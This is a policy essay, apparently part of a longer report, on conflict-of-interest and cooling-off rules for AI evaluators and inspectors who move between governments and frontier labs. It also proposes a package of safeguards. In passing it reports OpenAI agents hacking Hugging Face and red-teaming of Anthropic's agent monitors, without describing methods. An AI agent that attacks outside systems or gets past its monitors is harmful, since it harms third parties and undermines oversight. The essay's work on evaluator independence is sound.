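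### The right to work

EU law protects the right to work and to choose an occupation, so an agency may restrict that right only when the restriction is proportionate and necessary for a legitimate public interest. The EBA relied on this right when it imposed conditions on Farkas's move instead of banning it. Change Finance, the coalition of civil society groups that brought the complaint, replied that a ban would have left him free to take other jobs. O'Reilly agreed that a ban would have been proportionate in his case and suggested a limit of about two years.

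A ban is easier to justify for an executive with many possible employers than for a specialist with few. A toxicologist who has spent her career on one type of product may find that the ban covers every suitable company. If the agency sets out clear criteria when it recruits her, she can decide whether to accept the restriction. The agency can also pay her while she waits, as the EBA did during Farkas's last three months.

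Paying the inspector during the waiting period weakens the deterrent only a little. In the earlier example, a lenient finding was worth 150 to her with no waiting period and 110 with one unpaid year. If the agency pays her usual salary of 100 during that year, the finding is worth 120. The wait then reduces the finding's value by 30 instead of 40, which keeps three-quarters of the deterrent effect.

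### The effect on recruitment

A waiting period also makes the agency a less attractive employer. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer new candidates ran for American state legislatures after their states adopted restrictions on later jobs. Legislators are a poor comparison for inspectors because they must win elections and seldom need a rare technical skill. But the finding shows that people may consider their later careers before entering public service.

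Kalmenovitz and colleagues predict in their October draft that doubling the one-year restriction on federal employees would reduce the supply of recruits by only 0.13%. That figure comes from a model, not an observed change in the law, and it averages over a huge workforce in which most people will never reach the threshold. An agency that needs one of a dozen specialists in the world could lose a far larger share of its potential recruits.

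The length and terms of the restriction matter a great deal. In the earlier example, a lifetime ban cost a candidate who saw a 30% chance of moving to industry 450 in expected earnings. A one-year paid wait would reduce the value of the move from 1,500 to 1,200, so her expected loss would be only 90. The agency could offset that loss by paying her 18 more a year for five years, compared with 90 more a year under the lifetime ban. With the paid wait, it would also have to pay 100 to each person who waited.

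The CLS Blue Sky Blog article on financial regulators recommends that limits vary with the agency a person leaves and the role they take up. This would also do less harm to recruitment. An agency might forbid a senior official from running a lobby group for two years but let a junior analyst join a laboratory with no cases before the agency. However, each exception requires a judgement, and both EFSA and the EBA were too lenient when a senior colleague wanted to leave. An agency that allows exceptions should therefore have someone outside the departing person's chain of command decide on them and publish the reasons.

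## Moves between governments, AI testing bodies and frontier labs

In September 2026, two people who had shaped how governments test AI took posts at frontier labs within a week of each other. Matt Clifford, who had helped set up the UK AI Security Institute, joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who evaluated models for the American government, joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Both planned to keep a public post as well, unlike Renckens and Farkas, who had left their agencies before they started work in industry.

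People who have moved between governments and labs include testers, policy officials and outside advisers. A former tester knows how a government is likely to examine the next model. A former policy official knows what ministers want and may still have friends among them. An outside adviser may know something about both testing and policy, and often holds another job while advising. Only the testers are AI inspectors, so the other cases provide little evidence of whether inspectors are lenient with labs.

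### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Clifford was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with British public money. He had also advised the Prime Minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, he helped build the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the UK AI Security Institute.

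Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to join Anthropic, the science minister later told Parliament in a letter (McDonald, 2026). They assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and decided that he could stay at ARIA with safeguards. He would stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA's information was not to be used to the company's advantage. The top civil servant in the department that sponsors ARIA agreed to these terms in August.

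Anthropic's appointment of Clifford as managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September. He was to deal with governments outside North America. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she described the new job as a "global lobbying role". She saw "a clear conflict of interest" in Clifford's plan to keep chairing a body that invests public money in research, much of it related to AI.

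Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made and how it had protected confidence in ARIA's independence. She also asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, "intentional or otherwise". Finally, she asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to be managed by recusal.

ARIA and Anthropic defended the arrangement in statements to the news site Sifted that The Next Web relayed. ARIA said the department had formally reviewed it and agreed robust safeguards. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them separately with outside lawyers. ARIA holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers, so its chair would have been working for one of its suppliers.

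Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He said he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, while *The Guardian* reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Both accounts could be true, because a parliamentary committee's attacks on the chair would distract from the agency's work. At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

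Onwurah called the resignation the right decision but still wanted to see the assessments and learn how the situation had arisen. McDonald replied on 18 September with new conditions for the two-month transition. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and could not use his position to help the company raise funds.

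These terms look stricter than those McDonald described for August, although the August arrangement had no announced end date. Either the first safeguards were too weak or the department tightened them because of the publicity. McDonald said he was confident in the current safeguards but had asked officials to consider how to strengthen the process. He did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough.

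Recusal was probably a poor fit for this case, since a chair who must leave the room whenever a decision might favour one AI company will be absent often if much of the agency's research involves AI. Recusal also doesn't address the knowledge he already has. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position later. The Ombudsman made a similar argument about Farkas.

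According to The Next Web, nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper. ARIA funds research and does not inspect Anthropic, so the case is not evidence of lenient testing. It does show that a department can follow its procedure for examining a conflict and still reach a decision that lasts less than a week once it is public. The department was judging the chair of a body it sponsored, and the first outsider to examine the arrangement in public objected within two days.

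### People who tested models

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, on how to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. When he joined the US government's testing body in 2024, he gave up his place on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). In government he designed and ran tests of leading companies' models and assessed the risks those models posed to national security.

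Press reports of his appointment at OpenAI conflict. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit, while Financial News states that he had left the testing body but also that he was still an adviser in the same department. The OpenAI Foundation said that he had a seat on its board but would be only a non-voting observer on the company's. He also remained a senior technical adviser to the government body, where he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

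The recusal from all evaluations matters because a director of OpenAI might also have reason to judge its competitors harshly. But evaluating models was a large part of his work, and the American body can't easily spare one of its best-known experts. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure), that budget would pay for 33 people, with almost nothing left for computers.

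Christiano's new role is also formally one of oversight. He joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A participant in an online discussion of his move, *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, quoted this power from an agreement with California's attorney general. But the foundation owns a significant stake in the company, which another participant put at 26%, so delaying a release to protect the public could cost the foundation money.

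In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Someone hoping to please an employer would probably have written something milder, but the statement does not show how he had treated OpenAI's models while in government.

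Some participants in the discussion were unconvinced. One argued that AI companies had already captured much of the AI safety field, and that links with OpenAI had led researchers, himself included, to behave with less integrity. Another thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and others to stay independent, even if those who joined could then say less in public.

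A participant in the discussion also asked whether Christiano had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement, which reportedly included a promise not to disparage the company. Someone who appeared to be Christiano replied that he had signed it, but disputed the participant's reading of its legal and practical effect. He added that he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still owned none. Whether or not the promise still bound him by then, a testing body would want to know if any of its evaluators had agreed not to criticise a lab, and an ordinary declaration of interests could easily miss such an agreement.

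Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic to lead its work on beneficial uses of AI.

Two senior staff at the UK AI Security Institute came from labs but did not return to one when they stepped down. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become the institute's research director and later became its chief scientist. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was returning to California for family reasons, would start a non-profit for alignment research, and would continue to advise the institute. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, stepped down as full-time chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of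 the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Irving also wrote that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about was best done inside AI companies. He later decided this was wrong and blamed his "AI lab blinders" and a degree of groupthink among company researchers. This is a rare first-hand account of the shared outlook that worries critics of the revolving door, and it partly supports them. But his view changed after he moved to government, which suggests that such an outlook can fade. He was writing about where research should happen, so he may never have been lenient towards DeepMind.

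A past job at a lab can also keep someone out of a government testing job. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to head its testing body, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Before he had completed the formalities, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, *The Washington Post* reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

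The White House may have worried that Burns would favour Anthropic, his old employer, or he may have lost the post because officials disliked the company, which had quarrelled publicly with the administration over regulation. The reported objection did not mention OpenAI, where he had also worked, which fits the second explanation. A rule listing in advance which past ties disqualify someone, like EFSA's table, would make it harder to use a conflict of interest as a pretext.

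Fall resigned after three months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. According to the Associated Press report, the body has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. If the critics are right, the administration could soften a finding after an honest inspector had written it, and rules about the inspector's next job would not prevent that.

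Very few moves by testers to labs are publicly documented, and most of those involve people at the top. Such moves may still be common, since organisations seldom announce where a junior evaluator has gone. None of the named cases includes evidence that a tester softened a finding for a future employer, so the worry about AI inspectors rests more on comparisons with patent examiners and credit analysts than on cases in AI. Outsiders also cannot check how the American body has treated any particular lab while it keeps its results private.

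### Officials who made policy

Moves by policy officials are much better documented. The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group, has counted 98 former senior staff of the Biden administration who went on to AI companies. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), the group argues that such hires help the industry obtain lax regulation and lucrative contracts.

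The count includes companies as large and varied as Amazon, so some of these people may have little to do with AI policy. The group also accepts that the next administration may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay. Like the count of former SEC staff, this one does not show whether anyone did a favour.

Some recruits worked on policies that affect their new employers. Dean Ball helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser in 2025, and OpenAI hired him a year later to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Anthropic, which was at odds with the same administration, appointed a former deputy chief of staff from Trump's first term to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*. He had been out of government for years, so he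 probably offered contacts and judgement more than current inside knowledge.

Labs also hire officials for skills that have little to do with regulation. OpenAI said that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that by November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign spies. The public may benefit if these recruits stop a hostile state from stealing a powerful model, but they could also give a lab privileged access to their old agencies.

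Bicer (2026), in *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles*, reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel feared technology companies were trying to weaken regulation by hiring people who had served at the highest level of government. Bicer also noted that Onwurah's committee was already examining the subject in August, before Clifford's appointment became public.

The table lists the main named moves and the conditions attached to them. "None reported" means only that the source mentions no condition.

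| Group | Person and background | New role | Date | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Paul Christiano, adviser at the US testing body | OpenAI Foundation board | September 2026 | Recusal in government from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations | OpenAI Foundation |
| Testers | Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK institute | Founder of a non-profit; still advises the institute | 2026 | None reported | *Reflections on AISI* |
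| Testers | Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK institute | Hoover Institution fellow; vice-chair of the institute | September 2026 | None reported | Cabinet Office |
| Testers | Collin Burns, former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI | Chosen to head the US testing body | April 2026 | Department replaced him before he had settled in | Mitchell |
| Policy officials | Dean Ball, White House adviser | Head of an OpenAI policy team | July 2026 | None reported | Dina |
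| Policy officials | Chris Liddell, deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic board | February 2026 | None reported | Financial News |
| Policy officials | Paul Nakasone, head of the National Security Agency | OpenAI board | 2024 | None reported | ABC News |
| Policy officials | Rishi Sunak, British prime minister | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft | In post by August 2026 | No lobbying the government for Anthropic | Bicer |
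| Policy officials | George Osborne, British finance minister | Head of OpenAI's international expansion | In post by August 2026 | None reported | Bicer |
| Outside advisers | Matt Clifford, chair of ARIA and former adviser to the Prime Minister | Anthropic's head of international affairs | September 2026 | Recusals, limits on information and, later, no new partnerships | McDonald |

### Which rules apply to them

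British rules on outside appointments require former ministers and the most senior officials to seek advice on new jobs for two years after leaving. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments gave this advice until the government closed it in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission now deals with senior officials, and the Prime Minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards deals with former ministers. For most other civil servants, including ordinary testers at the UK AI Security Institute, their own department decides. This is a weak point because a department that is short of testers may be reluctant to offend a lab that gives it voluntary access to models.

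The old committee thought Sunak's role at Anthropic could appear to offer "unfair access and influence", so its advice barred him from lobbying the government for the company. He could still tell Anthropic how ministers think. Bicer reports that Sunak's work was to be internal and that he would give his earnings to charity. Osborne left office in 2016, so the two-year period had ended long before he joined OpenAI.

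A separate code for board members of public bodies covered Clifford's post at ARIA and left the decision to the sponsoring department. He was taking a second job while still in the first, so a rule for people who have left their posts would not have resolved the conflict.

American law also restricts former officials' contact with government more than their work for companies. Former federal employees may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, if they took a substantial part in it and it involves the same parties. Better-paid officials are also subject to the one-year restriction. Neither rule stops a former tester from helping a lab prepare for government evaluations, though an inspectorate would probably worry more about that than about lobbying.

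A different American law normally bars serving officials from taking part in government matters that affect the financial interests of any organisation of which they are a director. Christiano's recusal from OpenAI matters therefore reflects a legal duty as well as courtesy. His promise to avoid all model evaluations probably goes further than the law requires, because evaluating a competitor's model would not always affect OpenAI's finances.

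Staff of the EU's AI Office work for the European Commission, so Article 16 of the Staff Regulations gives the Commission power over the jobs they take after leaving. A scientific panel of outside experts advises the Office and can alert it to serious risks from general-purpose models. The AI Act requires these experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and to publish a declaration of interests. This is broader than EFSA's approach, which mostly covers ties to the expert's own subject. But the Act itself has no rule on the jobs experts may take after leaving the panel.

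Rules for people leaving a post also work badly when those people keep some role. Irving advises the UK institute while running a non-profit in the same field. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's adviser on AI until March 2026 and then joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Trump has since asked that council for a report on AI risks. For people with several part-time roles, paid or unpaid, declaring current interests matters more than a waiting period, because the waiting period may never begin.

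Private evaluators' staff are not government employees, so the laws on public office do not stop them from joining a lab a month after investigating it. One such evaluator is METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Christiano. In August 2026, METR published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. Any waiting period for its staff would have to come from METR's own policies or its contracts with staff and labs.

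## What the evidence supports for AI inspectors

Evaluators began working inside frontier labs in 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Later, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

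An evaluator based in an AI lab learns its secrets and works beside people who could later hire her. There is very little direct evidence on how AI inspectors behave in that position, so most of the case for any rule has to rest on evidence from other fields.

### What carries over from other fields

Patent examiners and credit analysts generally did good work but favoured organisations they were about to join. AI inspectors probably have similar incentives. A lab benefits from a clean report, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests behind it. But labs also need people who can find flaws in models, just as investment banks wanted Moody's most accurate analysts.

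The size of the effect at the patent office does not apply to AI evaluators. Patent examiners decide hundreds of cases more or less alone, while an AI evaluator works on a few models, and a colleague with the same access can rerun many of her tests. She has discretion mostly over how hard she tries to draw out a dangerous capability, whether she asks for more access, and how she words the risk. Leniency would probably appear in these choices rather than in a false score, which makes it harder to detect because there is no result to check when a test was never run.

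WHO's secrecy about its advisers made people suspicious even though the Fineberg review found no commercial influence. The European Banking Authority's conditions on Farkas did not satisfy the Ombudsman because nobody outside could check them. Both problems would be much the same in AI. EFSA managed to fill its panels after it barred people with current industry jobs or shares, but this is a less certain guide for AI. EFSA lost up to 30% of experts in the fields closest to industry, and AI evaluation may be even closer to industry.

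### Where AI inspection differs

Few companies can offer an AI inspector a job that uses all her skills. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of frontier companies. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the group is so small that an audit firm may struggle to keep each frontier client below 10% or 15% of its fees, the usual limits in other industries.

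Che's argument that the hope of a job makes officials stricter applies best where many employers compete for inspectors and can see their work. In AI, few labs compete for inspectors, and confidentiality agreements may hide what they did. Publishing more of their work would help. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research has linked to better results in financial audits. A signed public report would also show rival labs who had found a flaw that others missed.

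Share ownership complicates the pay gap between government and industry. Brundage and colleagues note that government bodies may have salary caps, while many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies. Former employees may be unable to sell their shares quickly because many of these companies are not listed on a stock exchange. For example, an inspector might earn 100 a year and still own shares worth 1,000 from her last job (both figures are invented). If her report delays a release and the company loses 3% of its value, she immediately loses 30, or nearly four months' pay. She bears this loss even if she never wants to work for a lab again.

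Those shares could also make her too harsh on a rival company, because a damaging report might raise the shares' value. A rule that covers only shares in the company under evaluation therefore misses part of the problem. This matters for frontier labs because they compete directly with one another, though it would hardly matter in an industry with thousands of companies.

AI inspectors may also stay in public posts only briefly. Chris Fall resigned as head of the American testing body after three months, and the body's first director left in 2025. Ordinary testers may stay much longer than directors, so these departures are weak evidence about them. But the IAEA's normal limit of seven years would be a long career in this field, since the main British institute was founded only in 2023.

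Secret test methods make inside knowledge more valuable to AI companies. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, keeps some of its tasks entirely private. For other private tests, it withholds the answers from companies and reports only overall scores, so that they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks. Evaluators at a discussion summarised by UK AISI, the British institute, also saw a tension between being open about methods and keeping dangerous capabilities hard to reproduce.

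A former nuclear inspector knows how her agency looks for discrepancies, but a former AI evaluator may remember the actual test questions. The evaluator's old employer can replace the questions she saw, which takes expert time but protects the test even if she breaks her promise of confidentiality. A cooling-off period protects the test only while it lasts, unless her former colleagues write new questions before it ends.

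### A future employer and a home government

The most capable labs and the means of testing them are concentrated in a few countries. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four companies that gave METR non-public information for a report on frontier risks, are all American. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the companies under evaluation and institutions in a few rich countries hold most of the computers, data and model access that rigorous evaluation needs.

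An inspector from one of these countries could therefore want to please both a lab and her own government. If her government sees the company as a national asset, it might want a mild report, and both pressures would favour leniency. If the government has quarrelled with the company, the two pressures conflict. The White House reportedly had Collin Burns removed from the top American testing job because he had worked for Anthropic, so a government career can depend on how officials feel about a particular lab.

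That case shows political pressure over an appointment, not over a finding. The idea that a home government could sway an individual AI inspector is an inference from that case and from the incentives of IAEA staff. It deserves some weight because the usual remedies for industry ties do not address this risk. An inspector who owns no shares and never wants to join a lab may still need her government's support to get her next post.

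An inspector from another country must be able to do the work independently to be an effective safeguard. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. An inspector who relies on a colleague's government for computers and model access cannot easily challenge that colleague's result.

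### What the current proposals recommend

Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and labs in either direction. They accept that a long wait may be impractical because so few people have the expertise. In that case, a recent lab employee could work as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. Lead auditors would own no direct shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would disclose any they hold.

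A narrow role preserves much of a specialist's expertise, as with EFSA's hearing experts. But the subcontractor might do all the important work while the lead auditor merely signs it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that it could happen under any conflict-of-interest rule. They see the risk as another reason to require the lead auditor's signature. The signature helps only if she knows enough to disagree with the specialist, so the rule needs at least two people who understand the system.

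The paper has more than 40 co-authors, several of them from organisations that evaluate frontier models and could gain from a growing market for audits. One co-author, Dean Ball, joined OpenAI later in the year. These ties show how hard it is to find specialists with no interest in the outcome, but they do not make the proposals wrong. The paper states that its co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

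Charnock and colleagues are more cautious about restrictions. They list rotation and cooling-off periods as possible safeguards, but warn that rotation disrupts continuity because each new evaluator has to learn the lab's systems, and that cooling-off periods could make recruitment harder. They think a blanket exclusion of people with past ties to labs would be impractical and undesirable. They prefer disclosing conflicts and managing them proportionately, with periodic review by colleagues who do not work inside the lab.

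They also give a reason for cooling-off periods that is unrelated to leniency. An evaluator inside a lab may learn trade secrets, so the lab has an interest in keeping her away from its competitors for a while. American law already bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work with a bank they supervised, but not with its rivals. An AI inspectorate that adopted both kinds of restriction could temporarily bar an inspector from almost all jobs in the industry. If there were five labs and she had examined one, the bank-style rule would bar her from that lab and the trade-secrets rule from the other four.

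AEF-1, a standard written by members of the AI Evaluator Forum, focuses on the terms of each evaluation. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the results. Kalkar and colleagues also take from it a rule that people must recuse themselves if they or their immediate family own direct shares in the company being evaluated. That rule is stricter than the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which would let a shareholder work on the audit in a junior role.

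SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, accepts money from some companies to cover its costs and takes none for other work. It discloses which arrangement applies and does not let companies redact unfavourable findings. These protections are useful against pressure from a current client, but they do not address the conflict of interest of an evaluator who hopes to work for that client later.

Kalkar and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposal on funding. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and an administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would choose who evaluates whom. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a more lenient one. This addresses a source of leniency that rules on job moves do not. An evaluator who never wants to work for a lab may still go easy on it because her organisation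 needs the next contract.

Private evaluators may face rules on their staff's later jobs as new laws begin to cover their work. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California has created an official designation for verification organisations that can show expertise and independence, although developers do not have to use them. A state that designates evaluators could require them to restrict or publish their staff's later jobs, since laws on public office do not cover those staff. But the Illinois requirement will also increase demand for auditors, and long waiting periods between jobs would reduce the supply.

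### What a paid waiting year costs

A hypothetical inspectorate illustrates how much the cost of these rules depends on how long inspectors stay. The agency has 120 inspectors and replaces everyone who leaves. Each inspector needs six months of training and, after leaving, receives a full year's salary while waiting to take another job.

| | Average stay of seven years | Average stay of two years |
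|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who leave each year | About 17 | 60 |
| Share of service spent in training | 7% | 25% |
| Trained inspectors at any time | About 111 | 90 |
| Addition to payroll from the paid year | 14% | 50% |
| Cost of one year of trained work | 1.23 salaries | 2 salaries |

If inspectors stay *T* years on average, 120/*T* leave each year, training takes 0.5/*T* of their service, and the paid waiting year adds 1/*T* to the payroll. The agency pays for training and the waiting year once per person, however long that person stays, so both cost much less per year of service if inspectors stay seven years rather than two.

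The value of the rules also depends on how long inspectors stay in the job. A limit on how long an inspector may cover the same lab has little value if she leaves after two years anyway, because she has had less time to grow close to the staff. Exit rules matter more when stays are short, because the months before a move may be the riskiest. Inspectors in their last year do about 15% of the work done by trained inspectors when stays last seven years, and two-thirds of it when stays last two.

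Agencies with short stays therefore have the greatest need for exit rules, but they are also the least able to afford them for every leaver. Such an agency could limit the paid year to people with the most influence or the most sensitive knowledge. If this covered one leaver in four, the agency would be paying 15 people to wait at any time instead of 60. This would add 12.5% to the payroll, slightly less than the full rule adds with seven-year stays.

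Reviewing past findings would cost even less. If a colleague took two weeks to re-examine one leaver's recent work, reviewing all 60 would take 120 weeks a year, or about 2% of the inspectors' total time. The example assumes that every leaver wants a job the rule restricts. Many would go to universities or other public bodies, so the paid year would cost less than estimated. The agency would also save money if the wait persuaded some people to stay longer, but the wait might equally deter people who would have made good inspectors.

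### The options compared

The table lists eight measures. The ratings in the last column cover only evidence that a measure makes findings more accurate or less lenient, since a measure can protect an inspectorate's reputation without doing either.

| Stage | Measure | What it blocks | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Sale of shares | A direct financial interest in a finding | Unlisted shares may be hard to sell, and some candidates will refuse | Weak: the incentive is clear, but its effect on inspectors is unmeasured |
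| Entry | Recusal from a former employer's cases | Loyalty, a grudge or a shared outlook | The team loses the person who knows the lab best | Weak and mixed: nursing home inspectors' past jobs affected their attitudes more than their enforcement |
| Service | Two-person findings | One person's power to do a favour | More staff time on each case | Indirect: favours were larger at the patent office, where examiners decided alone, than for corporate ratings, where committees decided |
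| Service | Rotation between labs | Closeness to one lab's staff | Time to learn new systems, and wider access to secrets | Weak: the IAEA's experience shows costs more clearly than gains in independence |
| Service | Notice of job talks | Favours while a lab is recruiting the inspector | Very little money, but it depends on her honesty | Moderate on the danger, weak on the remedy: analysts favoured companies they were about to join |
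| Leaving | Cooling-off for selected roles | An early reward, access to former colleagues and fresh inside knowledge | Salaries during the wait, and fewer recruits | Moderate: affected SEC lawyers brought more cases after a restriction began |
| Leaving | Look-back review | Past favours, including those for a job nobody had discussed | Reviewers' time and complete records | Weak: rating agencies must do it, but its effect on leniency is unclear |
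| Leaving | Publication of moves | Quiet moves that outsiders cannot question | Loss of privacy and suspicion of honest leavers | Weak: publicity changed Clifford's arrangements, but he was not an inspector |

None of the measures has strong evidence behind it, but some are easier to justify because they are much less burdensome. A notice of job talks takes a few minutes to write, so it is worthwhile even if it prevents only one favour in ten years. A compulsory waiting year for everyone needs much better evidence, since it could cost half the payroll and drive away the people who would have done the work.

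Requiring two inspectors for each finding probably offers the most protection for its cost. It works against any motive for leniency, including a hoped-for job, old friendships or pressure from a superior, as long as the second inspector does not share that motive. Nuclear power provides a precedent, as the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, according to Charnock and colleagues. A second signature alone would achieve little, so the second inspector needs access to the raw results and enough time to run a few tests that the first did not choose.

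Rotation is harder to justify. An inspector who moves to a new lab every two years, and needs three months to learn its systems, would move three times in a seven-year career and spend nine of her 84 months, or about 11%, learning new systems. An inspector who leaves after two years would never rotate. Rotation also exposes each inspector to the secrets of several companies, so more labs might object to her next job. It makes sense for someone who has worked inside one lab for years, but there is little reason to rotate an evaluator who visits for three weeks.

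Recusal needs limits for similar reasons. If an inspectorate recruits half its staff from one lab, a permanent ban on handling a former employer's cases would leave only the other half to inspect that lab. A two-year ban on leading such cases, with narrow technical work allowed during that time, would keep more of the expertise available. EFSA's waiting period is also two years, but nobody has shown that this is the right length for AI.

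### A package and the objections to it

The evidence supports a fairly modest set of rules. Inspectors who lead inspections or sign findings would own no direct shares in any frontier lab. Candidates who cannot yet sell their shares could do narrow technical work but would have to declare what they own. Inspectors would wait two years after leaving an employer before leading an inspection of it. Two people would have to agree on each important finding, and one of them would have to work outside the lab and never have been employed there.

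Inspectors would report contact about a job as soon as it begins, before any offer, and would then hand over any case involving that employer. When an inspector moves to a lab, someone else would review the inspector's recent findings about that lab and its closest rivals. The inspectorate would publish the move and any conditions. Only people who had led findings on the new employer, or who knew its private tests in detail, would have to wait up to a year, with pay, before starting the job.

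Critics of the revolving door could fairly say that this misses the biggest problem. Evaluators and lab employees often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could produce an intellectual "monoculture". Two inspectors who trained in the same circle may overlook the same danger, and a reviewer from that circle may later confirm their mistake, even if none of them wants a job in industry. Geoffrey Irving's account of his own "AI lab blinders" suggests that the worry is reasonable.

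The package only partly answers this. An inspectorate can choose the second person from another background, such as computer security, medicine or accident investigation, and pay to train people who have never worked at a lab. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest testing evaluators with simulated cases hidden among their normal work. An inspectorate could use these to check whether its staff miss flaws it already knows about. Such tests would reveal a common blind spot better than a favour to one lab, because they could catch a favour only if the inspector believed the simulated case came from the lab she wanted to join.

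A complete ban on moves would not solve the problem either, because inspectors would still come from the same small field and there would be fewer of them. The labs would then make more of the judgements themselves, and their employees have the strongest reason to share the company's view. The critics' objection is a much better argument for recruiting more widely than for stopping people from leaving.

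People who value movement between institutions could object that the package restricts careers to prevent a harm that nobody has documented in AI. None of the publicly known moves comes with evidence that a finding was softened. Good evaluators can already earn more at a lab, and every declaration, review and waiting period gives them another reason to go there directly. If only a few dozen people can do some of this work, losing three of them might do more damage than an occasional lenient sentence in a report.

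The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because outsiders could seldom detect one. The American testing body has stopped publishing its research, and companies may redact reports by private evaluators. Recruitment is the more serious concern, so the package makes only a few people wait before taking a new job and pays them while they wait. The other measures mostly take up the inspectorate's time and leave the inspector free to take the job.

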